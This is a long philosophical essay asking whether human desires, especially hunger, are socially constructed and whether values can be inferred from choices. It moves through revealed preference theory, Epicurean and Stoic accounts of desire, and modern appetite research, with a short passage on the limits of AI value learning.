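# Are human desires socially constructed, and can values be learned from observed choices?

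## What it means to call a desire socially constructed, and what a choice is taken to reveal

Desires are socially constructed when the practices of a society shape what its members want. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, and his Stoic rivals held that much human wanting, even in eating and sex, rests on value judgements learned from other people, that is, on beliefs that something is good, bad or needed. A separate tradition, which began in twentieth-century economics and later spread to artificial intelligence research, treats a person's choices as evidence of what they want or value. The two ideas are in tension, because if a desire was taught, the choice that follows from it is also evidence about the teaching.

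A man having dinner at a friend's house takes a third plate of stew. He may have worked outdoors all day and still need food, or he may simply like the stew. He may be full but eating out of politeness, because in some households a guest who stops at two plates insults the cook. Or he may believe what he heard growing up, that a grown man needs three platefuls to keep his strength, and may never have eaten less for long enough to find out whether it's true.

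A man might take a third helping because of need, taste, manners or a false belief that he needs the food, and more than one of these may be at work. Each explanation predicts different behavior. If the cook mentions that nobody minds leftovers, a guest who was eating out of politeness will stop. A word from a doctor may stop someone who falsely believes he needs the food. Neither remark will stop someone who is hungry. An observer who sees only the third helping doesn't know how the man would respond to either remark.

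Four terms help distinguish these explanations. A desire is any state of wanting something. An appetite is a desire with a bodily basis, such as hunger, thirst or sexual desire. The labourer eats from appetite, which the polite guest may lack. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, in this case having more stew above having no more. A value is something a person takes to be worth having or doing, such as health or hospitality, and people cite their values as reasons for their preferences.

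*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and a judgement in its favour, all things considered. The polite guest is disposed to take the third plate of stew and judges that he should, but he doesn't like it. A dieter who gives in likes the stew but judges that he shouldn't eat it. An onlooker could record a "preference" for stew in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the concept thin because it conveys that one option ranks higher but not why, whereas a concept such as health or beauty both describes and evaluates. On their account, people construct preferences out of values and reasons, and an observer who has only the rankings will struggle to predict how someone would want to choose in a new situation.

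### Causing a desire and making it what it is

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "socially constructed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) defines both. X causally constructs Y if X causes Y to exist or persist, or controls the properties typical of Y's kind. X constitutively constructs Y if X's conceptual or social activity is metaphysically necessary for anything to be a Y, meaning that nothing could count as a Y without it.

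A watch and a cocktail party show the difference. In practice, making a watch takes people who have the concept of a watch, but an object with exactly the same workings could, however improbably, have always lain on some heath. A cocktail party could not have existed without people, because, as the philosopher John Searle puts it, part of being a cocktail party is being thought to be one.

Desires come in both kinds. If a man likes heavily salted stew because his mother cooked it that way, her cooking causally constructed the liking. A quirk of his tongue might have produced the same liking without any social influence. The desire to become a senator, however, can exist only where an institution makes people senators. Without one, a person can still want power or want others to listen. The polite guest's desire is a mixture of the two kinds. His upbringing caused him to want to honour the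 cook, and a shared understanding among the people at the table makes a third plate count as an honour.

Senators are obviously a social creation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases overt constructions. The contested claims are about covert constructions, where a practice that nobody acknowledges produces something that people take for natural. The belief in three platefuls is an example, since the man who holds it feels that his own body demands the third plate.

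The claim that society caused a desire is informative only if it specifies an alternative. This man would have died in infancy if other people hadn't fed him, so in that sense society caused every desire he has, even thirst, and the claim is empty. We can instead ask whether he would still reach for the ladle if his family had taught him to stop at two rather than clear the pot. If he would, that part of his upbringing did not construct the desire. If he wouldn't, it did, though his biology may also have contributed, since the lesson would have had no effect if he never got hungry.

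### Origin, changeability and authority

Learning that society constructed a desire tells us where the desire came from, but people who make the claim usually mean more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their core motive is to show that the thing could be, or might have been, different. In 1999, the philosopher Ian Hacking described a bolder set of claims. Ramirez's *The Debunking Project and Feminism in Metaphysics* explains that to call X a social construct in Hacking's sense is to say that X need not have existed or be as it is, that X is quite bad as it is, and that people would be much better off if they did away with X or radically transformed it. These claims about history, worth and reform each need their own evidence.

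Calling a desire socially constructed raises three separate questions. The first is about origin, or where the desire came from. The second is about changeability, or how easily the desire can change. The third is about authority, or whether the desire deserves weight when the person decides what to do or when others try to do right by that person.

The origin of a trait does not determine how easily it can be changed. People learn their native language from others, so a child born in Lisbon who moved to Helsinki as a baby would grow up speaking Finnish instead of Portuguese. Yet an adult cannot decide to lose his native language, and learning that its words are conventions does not change this. Short sight, by contrast, is not learned from other people, but glasses correct it quickly.

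A desire's origin also doesn't determine whether we should act on it. The same parents may teach a child to share food with strangers and to despise the neighbours, and we can accept the first lesson and reject the second. An urge to hit somebody isn't justified by being untaught. How easily a desire changes is no better a guide. A smoker's craving may survive ten attempts to quit, even though he wishes it gone. Someone may lose the wish to visit a sick friend because of one rainy evening, when he ought to have gone.

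The origin of a desire does bear on its authority in one way, because it can give us reason to doubt the beliefs the desire depends on. Suppose the diner wants his third plate only because he was taught that his body needs it, and it doesn't. His desire then has no support because the belief is false, and he would be no better off if he had reached that belief on his own. But having been taught it gives him a reason to check it, particularly if his teachers gained something from his believing them. Philosophers use the term "informed preference" for the preference a person would have with true beliefs and clear reasoning. Epicurus relied on a related idea when he sorted desires by whether they answer to a natural need or to a groundless opinion.

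### Revealed preference

Economists had their own reasons for avoiding claims about what goes on in the diner's mind. According to Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, the consumer theory of the 1870s explained demand by utility, understood as a quantity of felt pleasure. In the 1930s and 1940s economists dropped both the quantity and the feeling, and kept only a ranking of options from better to worse. The American economist Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even this newer theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He argued that once utility had lost its standing as a psychological concept, using it to explain behaviour was circular: a man buys bread because it gives him utility, and the evidence for the utility is that he buys bread. His alternative started from purchases and required only that they be consistent with one another.

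A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to a person based on what the person chooses. Scholars dispute how far Samuelson meant to exclude mental states from the theory. Hands says the original intention was to move entirely away from subjective mental states. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, rejects the usual view that the young Samuelson was a committed behaviourist and finds that he advocated an ordinal-utility approach from about mid-1938. The programme has since split into several theories, as Hands (2014) stresses in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, but they share a core.

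That core is the weak axiom of revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* states that a person who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and not X from any budget that allows both. An observer can use prices to work out what was available. The cost of basket x at prices p is p·x, the sum of each quantity times its price. If a shopper buys x at prices p, and p·x is at least as large as p·y, she could have bought y but chose x instead. The axiom then requires that whenever she buys y at some other prices q, she cannot afford x, meaning that q·x is greater than q·y.

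An example with two baskets and two days is enough to show how it works. On Monday a loaf costs 1 coin and a cheese costs 2. On Tuesday the prices swap.

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A: 6 loaves, 2 cheeses | 10 | 14 |
| B: 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | 10 | 8 |

Suppose the shopper has 10 coins on Monday and buys A. She could have bought B with the same money, so her choice reveals that she prefers A to B. On Tuesday she has 8 coins and buys B. A now costs 14 coins, which is more than she has, so buying B doesn't show that she changed her mind, and her choices satisfy the axiom.

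Now suppose she spends her 10 coins on B on Monday, passing over A. On Tuesday she has 14 coins and spends them all on A, though B was available for 8. Monday's purchase puts B above A, and Tuesday's puts A above B. No single ranking yields both purchases, so together they violate the axiom.

A person can satisfy the weak axiom and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because they never reverse a choice between the same two baskets. EconPort, an economics teaching site, gives an example with three sets of prices and three purchases in which every pair of purchases passes the weak axiom but the three together form a cycle. The strong axiom rules out such cycles of any length. The weak axiom would be enough if economists could watch a person choose from every small set of alternatives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they do not have the resources to do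 so.

### What consistent choices leave open

The shopper's first pair of purchases passes the test, but it doesn't show that her preference was stable. She may have ranked A above B on both days and been unable to afford A on Tuesday, or she may have lost her taste for bread overnight and would have bought B on Tuesday with any amount of money. The second pair, which fails the test, is also ambiguous. She may be muddled, or she may have had one clear ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday. The axiom tests whether one ranking could explain all the choices, so a person whose desires are changing can fail it despite having a perfectly good ranking at every moment.

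Consistency also doesn't show that choices serve the chooser. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate behavioural preferences, the ranking that fits a person's choices, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitude to the options. They imagine someone who has a clear notion of what would make him happy but, because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb, always picks what makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, so an economist can write down the ranking they maximise, but it is the reverse of his actual ranking. This case is extreme, but the diner with the false belief is a milder example. He takes three platefuls at every dinner and passes every test of consistency, yet he would rather have stopped at two.

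The observer may also mistake what the options were. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives two candidates' files, stacked alphabetically, and picks candidate A without opening either file, because he likes taking whatever is on top. To an observer, this looks like a judgement of merit. An onlooker who describes the polite guest's options as "stew" and "no stew" likewise leaves out the one difference the guest cares about, which is whether the cook feels slighted.

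Inconsistent choices can come from an orderly procedure. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that another on the list beats on both stars and price, then compares the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both. With A, B and C on the list, the traveller rules out C and picks A over B. If B fills up, C stays in, and the traveller may prefer it to A. If so, the choice moves from A to C even though both were available throughout. This breaks the axiom, but anyone who knew the procedure could have predicted it.

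Some preferences never show in choice, because nobody is in a position to make the choice. Rubinstein and Salant give the case of two players who must match each other's action. Both would rather match on a than on b, but because neither controls what the other does, neither player's move reveals this preference. Table manners can work the same way. Every guest might prefer a custom of stopping at two plates but still take a third because that is the existing custom.

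Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, ratings or statements. Typically the machine looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, under which the observed choices come out as roughly the best ones available. For that to recover what someone values, the preference has to exist before the choice, stay the same during and after data collection, and show itself in behaviour. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace these assumptions to revealed preference theory. They read 94 papers from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. Their sample ends in 2024 and was built from citations to four well-known papers, so it represents the mainstream of the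 field better than its edges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue similarly that aligning a machine with a person's rewards assumes preferences that are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". A machine that treated preferences as asocial would conclude that the dinner guest likes stew. "Complete" means that the person can rank any two options, which is also open to doubt. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may find neither better, and not find them equal either.

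## Hunger in Epicurus and the Stoics: the bodily need and the taught opinion

In *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of short remarks (trans. Peter Saint-Andre, 2010), Epicurus says that the stomach has a limit, though most people in his day called it insatiable. He says people go on eating without limit because they hold a false opinion about how much it takes to fill them. A dinner guest might believe, for example, that a grown man needs three platefuls.

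Epicurus never held that society produces hunger. Someone who has gone two days without food is in pain without having been taught to be. In another of the sayings, Epicurus describes the body as crying out not to be hungry, thirsty or cold. People learn only an opinion about how much food they need and what kind, as the guest learned the number three from his family.

Epicurus wrote about three hundred books, and nearly all are lost. Three letters and two sets of sayings survive, along with quotations in later writers, many of whom disliked him. Much of what we know about his views on eating comes from Porphyry, a Platonist of the third century AD who borrowed Epicurean arguments for a book against eating meat. The emphasis on vegetables may therefore be partly Porphyry's.

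### Three classes of desire

In *Principal Doctrines*, a set of forty maxims, Epicurus divides desires into three classes. Some are natural and necessary, and some are natural but unnecessary. The rest, the empty desires, are neither natural nor necessary and arise from groundless opinion (in Greek *kenē doxa*, literally "empty opinion").

An ancient reader's note on this maxim, number 29, adds examples, according to a paraphrase on the website Epicurism.info. Drinking when thirsty is natural and necessary because it relieves a pain. Expensive food is natural but unnecessary, since it varies a pleasure without removing any pain. Wanting other people to put up statues of you is neither natural nor necessary.

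Epicurus gives a slightly fuller version in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, a summary of his ethics. The letter survives in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives from the third century AD (edited by R. D. Hicks, 1925). Epicurus lists three things that the necessary desires are necessary for: happiness, the body's freedom from discomfort, and life itself. A hungry person needs food for at least the last two.

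Epicurus sorts desires by whether they hurt when unmet, whether they have a limit, and whether their objects are easy to get. According to doctrine 26, a desire that doesn't hurt when unmet is unnecessary, and people can easily drop it if its object is hard to get or looks harmful. He thought pleasure reaches its maximum when pain stops, so once a meal has ended someone's hunger, further dishes vary the pleasure without adding to it. Desires that come from opinion have no such limit, and in doctrine 15 he writes that the riches opinion makes people want "have no end". Usener's *Epicurea*, an 1887 collection of Epicurean fragments, includes a line thanking nature for making necessary things easy to get and hard-to-get things unnecessary.

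| | Bread, when hungry | A costly fish | A statue in one's honour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the body hurt without it? | Yes | No, if there is bread | No |
| Does the desire have a limit? | Yes, the end of hunger | Yes, unless opinion takes over | No |
| Is it easy to get? | Usually | No | No |
| Class | Natural and necessary | Natural, unnecessary | Empty |

Epicurus classifies desires rather than foods, so two diners may order the same fish out of desires that belong to different classes. In doctrine 30 he discusses people who intensely pursue something natural but unnecessary, although they would feel no pain without it. He attributes the intensity to groundless opinion, and says that this opinion, rather than the nature of the desire, keeps the desire from fading. He has no list of forbidden foods, and he recommends plain meals partly because they leave people better able to enjoy an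 expensive one now and then. Similarly, according to the Standard Ebooks edition of Diogenes Laertius, he says the wise man may put up statues if he likes, but it doesn't matter whether he does.

An observer at the fish stall therefore can't tell from a purchase which class the buyer's desire belongs to. Seeing how the buyer responds when the price doubles would help. A buyer who just likes fish will take sardines instead, while a host who thinks his standing depends on serving a big fish will borrow the money. But the host's persistence isn't enough to show that his desire comes from opinion, because a starving man will also pay anything for bread. The two differ afterwards, when the starving man eats and stops but the host begins to worry about what his neighbour will serve next week.

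Two of the marks are weaker than they look, and one of them is pain. A man who expected a statue and didn't get one may lie awake in distress for months. To class his desire as unnecessary, Epicurus can count only pain that comes from a bodily lack. Porphyry reports a distinction of this kind, in a passage that Usener prints: some lacks cause pain, some things distress us only by being absent, and some desires come wholly from "empty and misleading beliefs". One could apply the distinction by asking whether the pain would remain if the person lost his false beliefs. Hunger would remain. The pain over the statue would remain only if honour really is worth having, and people disagree about that.

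Ease of supply can't define the necessary desires, because it depends on circumstances. The historian of philosophy A. A. Long points out that Epicurus assumes his followers live where the few things they need are available. In a famine, bread is as hard to get as fish, but it is just as necessary as before. Plutarch reports that Epicurus faced a similar shortage during a siege of Athens in the 290s BC and kept his companions alive by counting out beans. That necessary things are easy to get is a generalisation about ordinary times, useful mainly for reassuring people who fear going short.

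### Where empty opinions come from

Epicurus thought that the senses and feelings never err, and that mistakes enter when the mind adds an opinion to them. Language makes such mistakes easier. In the *Letter to Herodotus*, in *The Lives and Opinions of Famous Philosophers*, he argues that words began as sounds people made naturally in response to feelings and impressions. Later each people fixed its words by agreement, and learned men introduced terms for abstractions. A word could then exist without referring to anything real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005) gives "death" as an example. Because we have a noun for it, being dead sounds like a condition a person could undergo, and so something to dread, even though the person no longer exists to undergo it.

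The fear of death then produces desires that no amount can satisfy. In another passage from Porphyry, people want unlimited long life, money and fame because they expect to accumulate more good things with more time, and because death terrifies them as something boundless. If a man piles up money to feel safe from dying, every sum seems too small because none makes him feel safe, and he mistakenly concludes that he needs more money rather than a different remedy.

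The Roman poet Lucretius, who followed Epicurus closely, linked the growth of such desires to wealth. In his account, early people had so little that they had to share to survive. They began to compete for luxuries only as goods accumulated, and rulers then held power through gold instead of physical strength. This is conjecture, since Lucretius had no records of prehistory to check it against. But it could explain why people with the same kind of body want little in one society and a great deal in another.

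The opinion behind a desire for food is often about whether there will be enough later. Epicurus writes that someone who isn't hungry, thirsty or cold, and is confident of staying that way, can rival the gods for happiness. Porphyry describes people who own a great deal but never stop working because they think they will run short. Another fragment compares people in this state to a patient with a fever, who is always thirsty and wants exactly what is worst for him. The comparison is apt because a feverish thirst feels just like any other thirst, and someone with an empty desire likewise can't tell that it is empty by how it feels.

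Whether a desire is empty is therefore a separate question from whether it was taught. A man could come to fear death by drawing a bad inference from a word, and the desires that followed would be empty even though nobody had taught him the opinion behind them. Epicurus's students, on the other hand, learned from him that bread is enough, a value judgement he considered true. Plutarch, in a passage that echoes the Epicurean classification, says that empty desires come "from without". That may be how most people get them, but a desire is empty because the opinion behind it is groundless, whoever supplied that opinion.

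In doctrine 20 of the *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus says that the flesh takes the limits of pleasure to be infinite, and that the mind has to work out where they are. This also makes it hard to attribute the error entirely to opinion, as his remark about the stomach seems to do. The two passages are consistent if the stomach stops hurting at a definite point but gives no sign that pleasure has also reached its maximum there. In that case people are susceptible to the false opinion before anyone teaches it to them, and a child who grew up alone might still need correcting.

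### How the Garden treated them

If an empty desire rests on a false belief, an argument that removes the belief should remove the desire. In his Letter to Menoeceus, Epicurus credits the pleasant life to "sober reasoning" that examines the grounds of every choice. He also told his students to ask of each desire what will happen if they get what they want, and what will happen if they don't. Someone who wants a statue is meant to notice that they won't go hungry without it.

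Epicurus didn't expect an argument to work the first time someone heard it. He ends the *Letter to Herodotus* by recommending it as an outline short enough to memorise, and he tells Menoeceus to go over the principles day and night, alone and with a like-minded companion. Eating cheap food was also part of the training. A student who gets used to it loses his fear of poverty, because he has already lived through what he feared.

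Seneca, the Roman Stoic, describes in his eighteenth letter how Epicurus tested the doctrine on himself. On certain days Epicurus ate very little, to find out whether he fell short of full pleasure, by how much, and whether the difference was worth much trouble to make up. The man with three platefuls has never tried this. Epicurus reported that he could feed himself for less than a penny, while his friend Metrodorus, who hadn't yet made as much progress, needed the whole penny. But Metrodorus may have needed more food because he was bigger. Epicurus could treat the extra food as a sign of less progress only if he already knew that the smaller ration was the natural one.

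Martha Nussbaum raises a related worry in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). She takes up the ancient comparison of the philosopher to a doctor, and argues that the schools of this period treated emotions and desires as intelligent responses that depend on beliefs and change with them. To show what the treatment would have been like, she sends an imaginary pupil called Nikidion to each school. In the hierarchy of Epicurus's Garden, a teacher decides which of Nikidion's beliefs are sick. She memorises his summaries, lives among people who accept them, and doesn't get a sympathetic hearing of rival views. If she says she still wants to be famous, her teacher can call that a symptom, and if she later says she is content, he can call it a cure, so he controls the evidence she would need to judge the therapy.

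In his notes to Diogenes Laertius, Hicks remarks on Epicurus's insistence on memorised summaries and his "passion for personal direction and supervision", which supports part of this picture. How much this damages the doctrine depends on the desire. With food, Nikidion has a check that her teacher doesn't control. If she lives on a penny's worth of bread for a month and starts fainting, she has learned something about her needs, whatever the community thinks. With fame, she has only her own sense of whether she misses it, which the training is meant to change.

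### The Stoics: no action without assent

Nussbaum finds the Stoic classroom less authoritarian than the Epicurean one, because Stoic teachers wanted pupils to rely on their own judgement. The Stoic theory of action made this almost unavoidable. According to the Stoics, when a hungry adult sees a dish of figs, it seems to him that eating them would be appropriate. He can accept or reject that thought, and he reaches for the figs only if he accepts it. The Stoics called the acceptance *assent* and the mind's movement towards acting an *impulse*. An adult's impulse always involves assent, while animals and small children act directly on appearances.

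The Stoic view goes further than Epicurus in one respect, since it holds that even a starving adult who eats bread has made a judgement. It doesn't treat hunger itself as a judgement. In *On Anger* Seneca sets aside reactions that no reasoning can prevent, such as shivering when sprinkled with cold water, and a hunger pang is a reaction of this kind. The Stoics held people responsible for how they act on the pang.

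The two schools also disagreed about what the glutton gets wrong. Epicurus thought he overestimates how much he needs. The Stoics held that only virtue is good, strictly speaking, and that food and health are things it is natural to select. In their view, the glutton's mistake is to believe that food is a good, and someone who ate the right amount could make the same mistake.

In his seventh book, Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoic explanation of where such judgements come from. Nature gives people sound starting points, but either the persuasiveness of things themselves or the talk of the people around them leads them astray. Only the talk is teaching in the ordinary sense. Calcidius, a writer of late antiquity, preserves an apparently Stoic account of how things could mislead a person without any talk. A newborn leaves a warm womb for cold air, and the midwife soothes it with a warm bath.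 The baby gets the idea that whatever is pleasant is good and whatever hurts is bad, and later hunger and fullness reinforce it. On this account, a child may form its first false value judgement from being fed when hungry, and some people would become gluttons even in a society that never praised feasting.

Seneca's letters apply these ideas to meals, often with sayings borrowed from Epicurus. In letter 4, which Usener excerpts, he says the law of nature asks us only to keep off hunger, thirst and cold, and that people sweat for superfluous things. In letter 16 he gives a test for telling natural desires from those that come from false opinion. Natural desires come to an end, as a road does, but someone who has lost the road can wander forever. If you have travelled a long way and the goal keeps receding, the desire came from false opinion. This is the Epicurean limit, with the useful addition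 that a person can apply it to his own history. In letter 119 Seneca calls hunger unambitious, since almost any food will end it.

Although Seneca borrows from Epicurus, the two disagree about pleasure. Seneca adds in the same letter that nature requires the belly to be filled, not delighted. That contrast would have made no sense to Epicurus, who thought that bread gives a hungry person the greatest pleasure. One ancient author quotes him as calling the pleasure of the stomach the root of all good. A Stoic and an Epicurean might therefore eat the same barley bread for different reasons, and an observer who inferred the same values from both meals would be wrong about at least one of them.

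### Cicero's objections

Cicero, the Roman statesman, attacked the classification in the second book of *De Finibus*, his dialogue on the ends of life. He first objects that Epicurus had only two kinds of desire, natural and empty, and made them three by counting a subdivision as a kind. The objection fits the wording of doctrine 29, but in the letter Epicurus divides desires exactly as Cicero thinks he should have, first into natural and empty, and then the natural ones into necessary and unnecessary. Elsewhere Cicero admits that the scheme is useful, though not very exact.

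Cicero objects on moral grounds to philosophers setting limits to desire. He argues that greed within limits is still greed, and that we should root it out. Applying this to hunger would be absurd. Cicero recognizes this and suggests keeping the word "desire" for the vices and calling hunger a need of nature. After that concession, he and Epicurus disagree about hunger mainly in vocabulary.

Cicero makes a better objection in the *Tusculan Disputations* when he writes that praise of a simple diet suits Socrates, but not a man who says that pleasure is the highest good. A hedonist would seem to have no reason to turn down fish. Epicurus would reply that pleasure has already peaked when the hunger stops, but this depends on a theory that other hedonists rejected. The Cyrenaics, a rival school that identified pleasure with active enjoyment, said that mere freedom from pain is the condition of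 a corpse. Ordinary experience supports them here, since most people who have had enough bread would still enjoy some fish, and would say that they enjoyed the meal more for it. Epicurus can say that the fish varies their pleasure without increasing it, but they may still want the variety.

Epicurus sets a limit on need and a limit on pleasure. The amount of food that ends hunger is a fact about the body, so someone who believes he needs three times as much is mistaken, whatever he thinks of pleasure. The claim that pleasure can't grow past the same point is much more doubtful. Epicurus needs that claim as well to show that someone who works overtime to buy good fish, knowing he could live on bread, is mistaken.

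### Infants, animals and the meaning of "natural"

A more general objection is that "natural" sounds like a description of what people want before anyone has taught them, but Epicurus also uses it to recommend desires. When he calls a desire natural, he already partly approves of it, though a desire's origin doesn't settle whether people should follow it.

The Epicureans answered by pointing to creatures that no one has taught. Diogenes Laertius reports their view that all animals welcome pleasure and resist pain from birth, by instinct and without reasoning. A newborn has had no time to absorb opinions, so its desires can't come from upbringing. Plutarch makes a similar case about animals in *Beasts are Rational*, a comic dialogue in which the witch Circe has turned a man into a pig and the pig argues that he is better off. The pig says that empty passions can't enter an animal's soul, but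 that in people they overrun the natural desires, like a mob of foreigners overrunning a city's citizens.

Cicero also answered the Epicurean appeal to uncorrupted animals. A stick may be crooked because someone bent it or because it grew that way, and likewise an animal that nobody has corrupted may still be a poor guide to how to live. The Stoics disputed the observation itself, and held that a newborn seeks first to preserve itself, with pleasure as a by-product. Seneca, in letter 121, describes a child learning to stand, who falls, cries, and gets up again despite the pain until it can do what its nature requires. If small children only pursued pleasure and avoided pain, they would stop trying to stand. An Epicurean could answer that the child puts up with pain for the sake of a greater pleasure later, but the Epicurean argument depended on the child not making such calculations.

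The appeal to infants does refute the idea that hunger is a social product, because babies want milk before they have opinions about it. It can't show that untaught desires are the good ones, since a desire can be bad without being taught, just as Cicero's stick can grow crooked without anyone bending it. Epicurus also can't consistently say that only untaught desires are good. He ranked friendship above everything else that wisdom provides for a happy life, and he urged young and old alike to study philosophy, which infants have no desire to do.

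Epicurus could defend himself better by giving up the appeal to origins. He openly values freedom from pain and fear, so "natural and necessary" can serve as shorthand for whatever a person must have to get them. Whether bread is enough then becomes a question one can investigate, as he did on his penny days. His argument would still rest on a norm, now stated openly, that some people don't share. In doctrine 7 he assumes that those who seek fame are really after safety, and if so, he can show them that they have chosen a bad means. But suppose someone knows that a statue won't protect him, that he will be dead when most people see it, and that he will lose sleep over wanting it, and he wants it anyway. The behavior of a newborn baby or Plutarch's pig is not evidence that he is mistaken.

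## Hunger and taste under modern test

Epicurus blamed false opinion for eating without limit. His claim covers what makes people start eating, what makes them stop, which food they want, and what sort of body they hope to have. Researchers have tested all four, and belief matters much more to some than to others. For each, we can also ask what an observer would learn from a year of a household's supermarket receipts, since revealed preference theory uses purchases as its starting evidence.

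### Starting a meal

In 1998 the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues gave lunch to two patients with severe amnesia who remembered almost nothing from more than a minute before. Ten to thirty minutes after each patient finished, the researchers offered another full lunch. They report in *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal* that both patients readily ate it, on three occasions each, and usually started on a third lunch after a similar gap. According to The New Daily's *Why some people just keep eating* (2023), one patient, R.H., said after his third lunch that he was going out to get a good meal, while two control subjects turned down a second lunch.

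Rozin and colleagues suggest that people often refuse food simply because they know they have just eaten what their culture counts as a complete meal. That knowledge is partly social, since people have to learn what counts as lunch. The patients had presumably learned this as children, but they didn't know that they had just eaten lunch.

Another amnesic patient, Henry Molaison, lost much of both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy. Stevenson and Boutelle (2024), in *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, report that he rated his hunger before and after meals for six days, on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. His ratings stayed around 50 whether or not he had just eaten, while all eight comparison subjects felt fuller after meals. He never complained of hunger when testing ran past a mealtime. When staff offered him a second main meal straight after the first,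 he ate everything except the salad and his rating rose to 75, so he could still feel some fullness.

Stevenson and Boutelle think people probably learn in childhood what an empty stomach means, by repeatedly finding that food is rewarding when their stomach rumbles. Noon on the clock comes to have the same meaning. If they are right, even the feeling we call hunger is partly learned. But a child could learn what a rumbling stomach means just by being fed, without being told, and what the child learns is true. The meaning of noon depends more on the household, because some families eat at noon and others at two.

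These patients are weak evidence about everyone else, because there are only a few of them and many had brain damage beyond the areas that support memory. However, the review *Cognitive Control of Eating* describes experiments in which healthy people ate less of an afternoon snack after recalling that day's lunch, but not after recalling the previous day's lunch.

When a child is born without leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases into the blood, the brain responds as if the body were starving, however much fat it has stored. *Effects of Recombinant Leptin Therapy in a Child with Congenital Leptin Deficiency* (Farooqi, Jebb and colleagues, 1999) describes the treatment of a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94 kilograms and was constantly hungry. After a year of daily leptin injections, she had lost 16 kilograms. Farooqi's team later treated three such children and measured how much they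 ate at a test meal. One child's intake fell by 84 per cent.

Epicurus said that people were wrong to call the stomach insatiable, but the girl's nearly was until leptin injections reduced her hunger, without the doctors persuading her of anything about food. He could reply that she was ill and that he meant healthy people, but he would then need a way to tell an ill eater from a mistaken one, since both overeat. Still, doctors know of very few people with her condition, and extra leptin does little for most people with obesity, who already have plenty. Her case therefore shows that a missing hormone can cause extreme hunger, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary dinner guest wants more stew.

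Purchase records are poor evidence of why people eat. A household that looks after R.H. might buy twice as many lunches as its neighbours, and so might a household with an untreated leptin-deficient child. An observer who saw only the purchases would attribute the same strong preference for food to both, although R.H. had forgotten eating lunch and the child was still hungry after eating hers.

### Stopping

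*Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans* (Brunstrom, Burn and colleagues, 2012) separated what people ate from what they thought they had eaten. The researchers gave tomato soup to 100 staff and students at the University of Bristol, in a bowl with a hidden tube in the bottom through which a pump could add or remove soup while the person ate. Half the volunteers saw 300 millilitres at the start and half saw 500. In each half, 25 people ate 300 millilitres and 25 ate 500. The researchers replaced six people who noticed something odd about the bowl.

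Right after the meal, people who had eaten more soup were less hungry, and the amount they had seen made no difference. Two and three hours later, those who had seen the larger portion reported less hunger, however much they had eaten. The next day, they also expected the same soup to be more filling than the other volunteers did.

The experiment was a weak test of how the amount eaten affects hunger. The soup contained 38 kilocalories per 100 millilitres, so the larger portion supplied only 76 more than the smaller one, about as much as a slice of bread. A difference of a thousand kilocalories might have had a clearer effect. The volunteers' separate ratings of fullness also showed no effect of the amount seen or eaten. Even so, a false belief about lunch changed how hungry healthy people felt in mid-afternoon, which is the sort of influence Epicurus had in mind. But the volunteers formed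 that belief by looking at how much soup was in a bowl, and it contained no judgement about what is good or what a person needs.

Some of what limits eating doesn't depend on any such belief. *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals* (2008) found that amnesic patients tire of a food they have just eaten, as other people do, even though they don't remember eating it. Tiring of one food evidently doesn't stop someone from starting another meal.

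The strongest evidence that the body helps control when people stop eating comes from drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Friedrichsen and colleagues (2021) gave 72 adults with obesity weekly injections of semaglutide, one of these drugs, or a placebo. After 20 weeks, the semaglutide group took in 35 per cent less energy than the placebo group at a lunch where people could eat as much as they wanted.

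In *Tirzepatide on Ingestive Behavior in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, Martin and colleagues (2025) reported a six-week trial with 114 adults. Tirzepatide mimics GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. By the third week, people on tirzepatide had cut their intake at a test lunch by about 525 kilocalories more than people on a placebo. They reported less hunger and fewer cravings but did not score significantly higher on deliberately restricting what they ate.

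Because the researchers assigned people to the drug or the placebo at random, both groups should have started with much the same opinions about how much a person needs to eat, and neither was taught anything about it. The drug group stopped eating sooner. Nobody measured those opinions directly, and a person who leaves half her lunch for weeks may well revise them, but in that case the smaller appetite came first and changed the opinion. Wilding and colleagues (2022) found that within a year of stopping semaglutide, people had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. This also suggests that a change of opinion isn't the main cause of eating less, since we would expect a corrected belief to last after the injections stopped.

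Epicurus could accept that a drug changes the stomach's limit, since his view requires only that a limit exists. His claim that people eat past this limit because of their opinions about how much they need is harder to defend, since a hormone can lead one person to overeat while another with the same opinion does not.

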